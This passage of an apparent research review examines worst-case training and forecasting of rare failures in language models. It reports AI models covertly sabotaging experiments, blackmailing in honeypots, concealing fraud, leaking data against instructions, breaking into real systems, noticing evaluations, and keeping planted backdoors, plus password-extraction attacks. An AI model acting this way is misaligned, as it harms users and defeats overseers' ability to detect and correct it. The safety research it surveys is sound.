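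Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the developer would see no failures 95% of the time. RePULSe also uses a second model to sample bad outputs, but it trains against them instead of measuring how common they are.

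Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by steering. They calculate how the model's activations differ on average between safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. Too much steering produces harmful answers that the original model would almost never write, which are of little use to the developer. The researchers therefore blend the two versions' next-token probabilities, or let the original model finish an answer that the unsafe version began. They choose the amounts by testing different settings on a tenth of the requests.

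With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It was also at least as accurate for made-up facts and excessive agreement with the user, two faults that appear on harmless questions. The advantage was larger for excessive agreement, which was rarer.

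The comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. By the 3/n bound, 10,000 samples without a harmful answer show only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, so they can't confirm much lower estimates, such as the five in a trillion that Angell and colleagues report for one request to Phi-4.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but any one estimate can be far too low. If half of a model's probability of answering harmfully came from a style of answer that the unsafe version wrote once in a million tries, 500 samples would almost always miss that style, and the estimate would be about half the true value. The method also needs access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

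A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same request in other words. The request with the five-in-a-trillion estimate asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Another language model reworded it 25 times without trying to get around Phi-4's training, and the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. So training could make a harmful answer much rarer on the test prompts but leave it fairly common on paraphrases of them.

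Estimates from many wordings were more useful. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewordings, and estimates from 30% of them predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was an easy test because a random split puts versions of almost every request in both groups.

### Why forecasts can come out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a small Qwen model, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts.

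They divide the forecast error into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}\approx T+C-G$$

$T$ is sampling noise. With a line fitted to the ten highest scores, it tends to make the forecast slightly too high. $C$ comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they level off. $G$ is positive when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the evaluation happened to miss, and zero otherwise.

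Ordinary safety training does not necessarily make these forecasts more accurate. Suppose the forecast for the highest risk score in deployment is 4 and the actual score is 10. If training halves every score, the fitted line shrinks in the same proportion, so the forecast falls to 2 and the actual score to 5. The gap narrows from 6 to 3, but the forecast is still 40% of the actual score because the scores have kept the same pattern. The same can happen with group DRO and CVaR, which may lower the worst scores but are not designed to make them predictable.

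### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part, which plays the role of the evaluation, and a large part, which plays the role of deployment. They fit the line to the small part and minimize

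$$\sum_j w_j\big(\hat Q_j-Y_j\big)^2$$

where $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the large part, $\hat Q_j$ is the forecast for it, and the weights $w_j$ make every tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The sum covers only scores rarer than any in the small part.

A model can lower this loss by becoming more dangerous. In one run, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets a prompt's score influence training only when this would lower the score.

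That run came from a password game, in which the system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the user prompts are attempts to extract it. GCG attacks made up 0.32% of the user prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained an agent to cross a grid with traps, where about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps.

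The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts. Direct risk minimization ignores the forecast and trains the model to lower its risk scores or, in the grid, to earn more reward. Calibration does not change the model and uses past errors to correct the forecast.

| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Less than 6 | 6 |
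| Direct risk minimization | Less than 6 | 15 |
| Training on the forecast error | About 60 | 14 |
| Direct risk minimization with calibration | Less than 6 | 26 |
| Training on the forecast error with calibration | About 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold cut in squared error is roughly an eightfold cut in the error itself. In the password game, training on the forecast error and minimizing risk directly both cut the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The advantage of training on the forecast error was therefore a better forecast, since the resulting model was about as safe as the one trained by direct risk minimization.

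Such a tiny probability comes from the model's prediction for the first token of its reply, and a model could keep that probability low but still leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. Neither trained version leaked it. If the replies count as independent trials, the 3/n bound puts the trained versions' leak rate below about one in 2,700. This is good evidence of improvement, but not of an improvement anywhere near 40 orders of magnitude.

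Results on the toxic user prompts were weaker. The first training runs ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it saves effort only if the developer will later make many forecasts from small evaluations.

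### Adaptive attackers and missing inputs

None of these methods measures the risk from an adversary who adapts. The 3/n bound holds for prompts drawn at random from the traffic, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. Redwood's contractors found failures with a tiny fraction of the estimated effort that random sampling would take. The time or computation an attacker needs is a better measure of this risk, but it applies only to the attackers someone has tested. Jones and colleagues add that a deliberate search can miss failures, or find ones too rare to occur in practice.

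A similar problem arises when the evaluation is missing a kind of input. A backdoor, for example, may produce no near misses to extrapolate from. Importance sampling can't supply the missing kind, because it estimates only the risk of the prompts it is given. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when evaluation and deployment prompts have almost the same distribution, by two standard measures, their worst scores can be arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

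They also tested what happens when evaluation and deployment contain different attacks. When the evaluation contained only the mildest family of password attacks and deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error before training rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced this error by a factor of 59, about the same reduction as without the mismatch. But that training used samples of the attacks missing from the evaluation, so it does not help with attacks that nobody has collected.

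A recent investigation shows that even deciding what to count can be hard. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four and no others as severe.

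Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so neither figure is the rate at which Claude would break in if it had the chance. The transcripts were also not independent trials, since all four incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner.

### What METR credits for low risk

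Developers have to judge the risk anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

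METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments twice in 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. Part of its confidence came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record covers real prompts, including some from attackers, but it is available only after release. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

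The October review was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

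In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test. Limited capability is easier to demonstrate, but it isn't evidence that training has made misconduct rarer, and it offers less protection as models improve.

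## What the cases share and where they differ

The ten main cases differ in who decides what counts as a failure, what the training data contains, and how far the gains spread.

| Case | Who defines the failing set | Does training contain examples of it? | Does the adversary in training adapt to the model? | What researchers measured | Did the gain hold on failures of a new kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
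| Group DRO on benchmarks (Sagawa and colleagues) | Researchers, by label and misleading clue | Yes, at least 56 per group | Only the group weights | Worst-group accuracy | In part. Accuracy fell sharply when a group's contents changed |
| Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (Chen and colleagues) | A staged attack on the provider's safety data | Yes | Yes, in which group it samples and how it displaces the parameters | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Across tasks and one other model. Nobody tested new sources of harm |
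| Risk-averse losses (Chaudhary and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | A reward or cost model | Only failures the model writes during training | Only the choice of outputs | Scores on hard prompts or within the worst fraction | Untested |
| RePULSe (Zhao and colleagues) | A reward model | Yes, if the proposal model finds them | Yes | Probability of low-reward outputs | Perhaps, in a test of one attack on ten prompts |
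| Redwood's classifier (Ziegler and colleagues) | Contractors and labelers | Yes, thousands | A little, between and within rounds | Time to find a failure | Not reliably. A team member found a flagrant failure in about 40 minutes |
| DACE and GPT-Red | An attacking model and an automated judge | Yes, new ones throughout training | Yes | Attack success rate | In part. Protection was weaker against attacks spread over several turns |
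| Anthropic's staged misconduct (Kutasov and colleagues) | Researchers, from a known failure | Yes in the honeypot data, no in the advice data | No | Misconduct in honeypots and audits | No with honeypot data, yes with advice data |
| OpenAI's rules against covert action | Researchers, in writing | Yes, one kind | No | Covert actions in 26 tests | Yes in staged tests, about half as well in realistic chats |
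| Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* | Researchers who planted the backdoor | None with the trigger | Researchers collected prompts on which the model failed | Backdoor behavior with the trigger | No. It stayed at 100% |
| LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Researchers, by choosing harmful answers | Harmful answers, but not the inputs that cause them | Yes, at every step | Attack success rate and safety scores | Largely, in models under 10 billion parameters |

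In the last two rows, neither training set contained the real trigger, yet LAT removed most of the triggered behavior from its models and adversarial training removed none. The comparison is rough because the models differed in size and in their backdoors, but it suggests that having examples of the failure matters less than whether the uncertainty set includes the failure.

### Two listed groups and one unlisted group

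A group DRO guarantee covers every mixture of the listed groups and nothing else. Suppose a developer lists groups A and B, but users also send prompts from a group C that nobody listed. Two candidate models have these expected losses:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C (unlisted) | Highest listed loss | Highest loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.00 |
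| Model 2 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

A developer using group DRO would choose Model 1, because its worst-group loss is 0.30 rather than 0.32. Model 1's expected loss is guaranteed not to exceed 0.30 on any mixture of A and B. But if one prompt in a thousand comes from C, the loss can reach 0.305, a change that few developers would notice. If attackers draw half of their prompts from C, it can reach 2.65. The objective does not limit the loss on C, which could have been 50 instead of 5.

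Adding C to the list without any examples changes nothing, because training can't estimate a loss on an empty group. C drops out of the maximum, and the developer is again comparing 0.30 with 0.32. In Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, the weight on C could only fall, because each update raises the weight of A or B and the rescaling then shrinks the rest.

The loss on C does have a bound if C shares enough with the listed groups. Suppose the model converts each input into internal features, and its loss depends only on those features and the correct answer. Then

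$$L_C\ \le\ \max(L_A,\,L_B)+M\,d$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the features and correct answers in C differ from those in the closest mixture of A and B. It is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $M$ = 5 and $d$ = 0.02, Model 1's loss on C would be at most 0.40. With $d$ = 1 the bound is 5.3, which is higher than $M$ and so gives the developer no information.

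This could explain why Anthropic's advice data worked. A user's dilemma and a honeypot look different as text, but a model may represent both as a conflict between a goal and an ethical norm, which would make $d$ small. Nobody has measured this distance. By contrast, a single backdoor phrase can move an otherwise ordinary prompt to $d$ = 1. Training can also increase $d$ by changing the features. For example, the model in *Sleeper Agents* learned to tell the real deployment tag from imitations.

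Even a complete list would help only if one model can do well on every group in it. Lynch and colleagues found opposite failures in their fraud scenario. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a founder conceal a $35,000 payment to himself. In another, it leaked information from his laptop and warned his investors, although he had told it to stop acting. Penalizing only the help with fraud might make the unauthorized leaks more common.

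### Why free reweighting can change nothing

CVaR needs no list because it lets the weight on each example vary separately. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) showed a drawback of this freedom in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They proved that, for classification, DRO over a divergence ball can return the same classifier as ERM. A divergence ball contains every reweighting of the training distribution within a set distance of it, often measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

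The reason is easiest to see when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The worst reweighting then puts as much weight as it can on the mistakes, whichever examples they are, so the result depends only on how many there are. Under CVaR's cap on the weights, a classifier with error rate $e$ has a worst-case error of

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, average error rates of 2% and 3% become worst-case errors of 20% and 30%, so the classifier that makes fewer mistakes on average also has the lower worst-case error. All classifiers with an average error rate of 10% or more have a worst-case error of 100%, so the measure can't be used to rank them.

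Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, so Hu and colleagues proved two more results. The first assumes that the developer knows the true training distribution and can choose any classifier. Under those assumptions, with a standard smooth loss and a differentiable divergence, at least one DRO solution makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. The second covers finite data and real models, including neural networks, provided that the model outputs a single number. Any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM could settle with a steeper loss, which responds more strongly to outliers. DRO may therefore produce a different model, but the theory gives no reason to expect that model to make fewer mistakes when the distribution shifts. Unlike the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, these results don't require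 the model to fit all its training data.

Fixed groups avoid the problem because all the examples in a group share one weight. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. An uneven classifier makes no mistakes on the large group and gets half of the small group wrong, for an overall error of 5%. An even classifier gets 6% of each group wrong. Free reweighting favors the uneven classifier because its overall error is lower, while group DRO favors the even one because its worst-group error is 6% rather than 50%.

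Hu and colleagues tested free reweighting and group weights with linear models. They measured error under the worst mix of groups within a fixed distance of the training proportions. On a letter-recognition dataset with the class labels as groups, this error was 36.6% with ERM, 34.7% with free reweighting and 22.5% with group weights. On a satellite-image dataset, it was 39.5% with ERM and 39.6% with group weights, so grouping by class did not help there.

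The theorems don't apply directly to the risk-averse losses for language models, which use graded scores and text that the model writes during training. Liu and colleagues did find large differences between models trained at different values of $\alpha$. But for a developer who only wants to know whether an output is dangerous, the loss is again 0 or 1, and CVaR ranks models exactly as the plain failure rate does, as long as that rate is below $\alpha$. Any advantage of training with CVaR then has to come from the graded severity scores or from how training proceeds.

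### Nearby inputs and the price of moving them

Reweighting can't create an input that the data lacks, but adversarial training can. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, treat it as DRO over a Wasserstein ball in which the adversary has a budget $\rho$ for the average cost of moving an example. In the more common version, by contrast, every example has its own limit. They then replace the budget with a price $\gamma$ and train on the loss

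$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

Here $z_0$ is a training example, $z$ is what the adversary turns it into, and $c(z,z_0)$ is the cost of the move. The developer can make changes to the correct label infinitely expensive, so that only the input moves. For any price, the loss satisfies

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]$$

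where $P$ is the training distribution and $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance for the cost $c$. The right-hand side is a certificate, because no distribution within the budget can have a higher expected loss.

The certificate is useful only if a search can find the supremum in $\phi_\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues guarantee this if the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the input changes, the penalty for moving an example curves upward at a rate of at least 1 before it is multiplied by $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ exceeds $L$. Suppose the loss is $z^2$, for which $L$ is 2, and the penalty is $\tfrac12(z-z_0)^2$. With $\gamma$ = 4 and a training example at 1, the adversary's best move is to 2, where the loss of 4 minus the multiplied penalty of 2 gives 2. With $\gamma$ = 1, this difference grows without limit as the adversary moves farther, so the supremum is infinite. A large $\gamma$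 corresponds to a small budget, so the theory covers only small to moderate changes. For networks built from ReLU units, which have kinks, Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

This reading supports transfer in one respect, since a Wasserstein ball can contain failures that appear in no dataset. But a guarantee over the ball could still miss an attacker. If a dangerous prompt is at distance 1,000 from the existing traffic, moving one prompt in a million there shifts the distribution by only 0.001, so the ball may well include traffic in which the dangerous prompt is rare. An attacker who sends only that prompt produces a distribution 1,000 away, probably far outside the ball. The certificate limits the average loss over the traffic, which is a poor measure of what that attacker can achieve.

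Language models also lack an obvious cost function for measuring how far apart two prompts are. Changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, and two requests for the same weapon may share no words. LAT avoids part of this difficulty by measuring distance between activations, which can change continuously by small amounts. It still lacks the certificate because nobody has shown that a language model's loss is smooth enough over the distances that a jailbreak covers.

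### The arguments for and against transfer

Group DRO, CVaR, adversarial training and LAT all minimize the highest expected loss over a chosen set of conditions, which is the first argument for transfer. A developer moving from bird photographs to dangerous text must change the set and the loss but can keep the form of the objective. In Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, this form also worked on a language model where a stable failing group existed.

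The practical lessons are also similar. More varied pretraining data consistently raised worst-group accuracy on the image benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly improved Claude by making its training data more diverse. In both fields, researchers found the limits of a method by testing it on failures they had left out of training.

Critics can reply that the common form hides the hard part, which is choosing the set. When someone is searching for failures, each round of training changes which case is worst. After Claude's blackmail rate had fallen to zero, Lynch and colleagues ran a new search and found other kinds of misconduct, as well as a failure largely confined to one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, while the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. A developer who observed only those ten models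 would have left covert sabotage out of the set.

The theory allows the worst case to change during training, as long as the set of allowed inputs stays fixed. Adversarial training repeats its search after every update because the worst input changes with the model. DACE and GPT-Red work this way, and DACE also lowered the success rates of attack families it never trained on. But nobody can write down the allowed inputs for text, and no search is certain to find the worst one, so the developer gets test results instead of a bound on the worst case.

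The more serious objection is that suppressing a known failure can remove a warning of other failures. High accuracy on waterbirds on land is itself the goal, whereas refusing blackmail in a honeypot matters as evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Training Claude on similar honeypots reduced blackmail in the test but did not improve its results on held-out audits. Supporters of transfer can reply that the audits revealed this, and that keeping test data out of training is ordinary benchmark practice. That reply is good but incomplete, because a held-out test loses its value if developers keep choosing training methods by its results, and a new kind of failure needs a new test.

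Staged tests can expose misconduct even when a model suspects it is being tested, though the numbers here are small. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

The case for transfer is strongest when a developer can collect the failures and those failures change little, as in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment. When people keep looking for new failures, developers can still use the repeated search, but they lose the guarantee that made the worst-case objective attractive.

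### Regularize until the worst group generalizes

On CelebA, group DRO helped only after Sagawa and colleagues stopped the model from fitting every training example. Language-model training uses constraints that look similar, but they protect useful behavior instead of closing a gap between training and test performance on a rare group. Sheshadri and colleagues penalized changes in a model's answers to ordinary chats. Chaudhary and colleagues penalized drift from the reference model, adjusting the penalty by up to 2% per update to keep the drift near a target. These constraints support the general advice to limit what worst-case training can change.

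Two other cases qualify the lesson. The drift penalty in RLHF limits how far training can lower the probability of a bad output, so a stronger penalty can leave dangerous outputs more likely. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment addressed a problem like the one in CelebA by displacing the parameters instead of preventing the model from closely fitting its training data.

Redwood's classifier comes closest to contradicting the worst-group results, because it seemed to have underfit its adversarial examples rather than overfit them. In both settings, a developer should check whether the model fails on the rare cases in training or only on new ones, and regularize more strongly only in the second case.

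### Balance the data

Kim and colleagues' dialect filters support this lesson most directly, since most of their gain seemed to come from group-balanced batches. DACE extends the lesson to data that doesn't exist yet, by rewarding the attacker for producing underrepresented kinds of attack.

In the clearest exception, Chen and colleagues found that sampling that corrected for group size did worse than using no groups at all, while adaptive sampling did best. The loss during training can therefore be a better guide to how often to sample each group than equal representation. Redwood also found no statistically significant benefit from training on extra copies of injurious snippets.

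Anthropic's results also qualify the lesson, because adding the missing honeypots to Claude's training data helped far less than improving the responses in them.

Backdoors contradict the lesson. There are no triggered examples to balance, and Clarke and colleagues showed that clean examples resembling the poisoned ones can make the bad behavior depend more closely on its trigger.

### Select models on the worst group

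On the benchmarks, choosing among finished models by worst-group accuracy mattered more than the choice of training method. Selecting by worst-group performance still makes sense for language models, since a good average can hide a dangerous minority of outputs. Kutasov and colleagues had a version of this problem when choosing training data. Keeping the honeypot responses that scored highest with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training worked even worse than keeping those in which the model declined the opportunity to misbehave. They believe the preference model's scores were a poor measure of good behavior in such situations.

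Applying the principle is harder because selection requires enough failures to compare. Redwood's four classifiers each missed only two or three injuries in random snippets, too few to tell the classifiers apart. Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs per scenario have the same limitation.

Forecasts could help when the evaluation contains no failures. Jones and colleagues predicted how often deployment queries would have more than a given probability of producing bad behavior, even when no evaluation query did. A developer could select the model with the lowest forecast, provided the evaluation queries came from the same source as the deployment queries and the forecast errors were smaller than the differences between models.

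In the honeypot case, unlike in the benchmarks, developers need separate failures for selecting a model and for the final check, preferably failures of different kinds. Once a developer has selected a model by its score on a set of known failures, that score is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe.

### Accept some loss of average performance

Group DRO cost 1 to 4 points of average accuracy in the 2019 comparison. Hu and colleagues give a formula for the trade-off. For one choice of divergence (Pearson's) and a small enough radius $\rho$, the worst-case error over groups is

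$$\bar e+\sqrt{\rho}\;s$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error and $s$ is the standard deviation of the error across groups, weighted by their size. The uneven classifier described earlier has an average error of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%. With $\rho$ at 0.04, its worst-case error is 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 8%, so the even classifier is better at 6%. With $\rho$ at 0.0025, the uneven classifier's worst-case error is 5.75%, and it wins. The radius thus sets how much average accuracy a developer is willing to give up for equal treatment of the groups.

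The LAT results support the lesson and suggest that the side effects can be much larger for language models. Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no change for Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench, a test of chat responses (0.836 with refusal training and 0.829 with LAT added). But Le and colleagues tested LAT independently and found that math accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that over-refusal rose with every LAT method they compared.

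The results for risk-averse losses are mixed. In the film-review task of Liu and colleagues, a model trained with $\alpha$ at 10% scored 0.66 on its worst 20% of responses, compared with 0.29 for one trained at 90%. On the worst 80% of responses, the 10% model scored lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.89. The standard deviations were about 0.25, so this reversal could be noise, but it is in the expected direction. On the harm-reduction task, the 10% model was better on both measures.

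Two cases appear to contradict the lesson. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment preserved accuracy on customers' tasks, though the researchers did not report whether it caused over-refusal. Redwood's team also detected no loss in its system's performance from adversarial training. The classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless snippets before this training and 24.5% after it. Readers preferred the filtered stories 49.3% of the time before and 49.4% after, where 50% means no loss of quality.

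Redwood's team decided beforehand how much loss of quality it would accept. It used the strictest threshold at which it could be 95% confident that readers would prefer the filtered text more than 48% of the time. That threshold rejected 50% to 60% of the continuations the generator proposed. That many refusals would be unacceptable in a chatbot, so its developer has to limit refusals of harmless requests as well as any loss in the quality of the answers.
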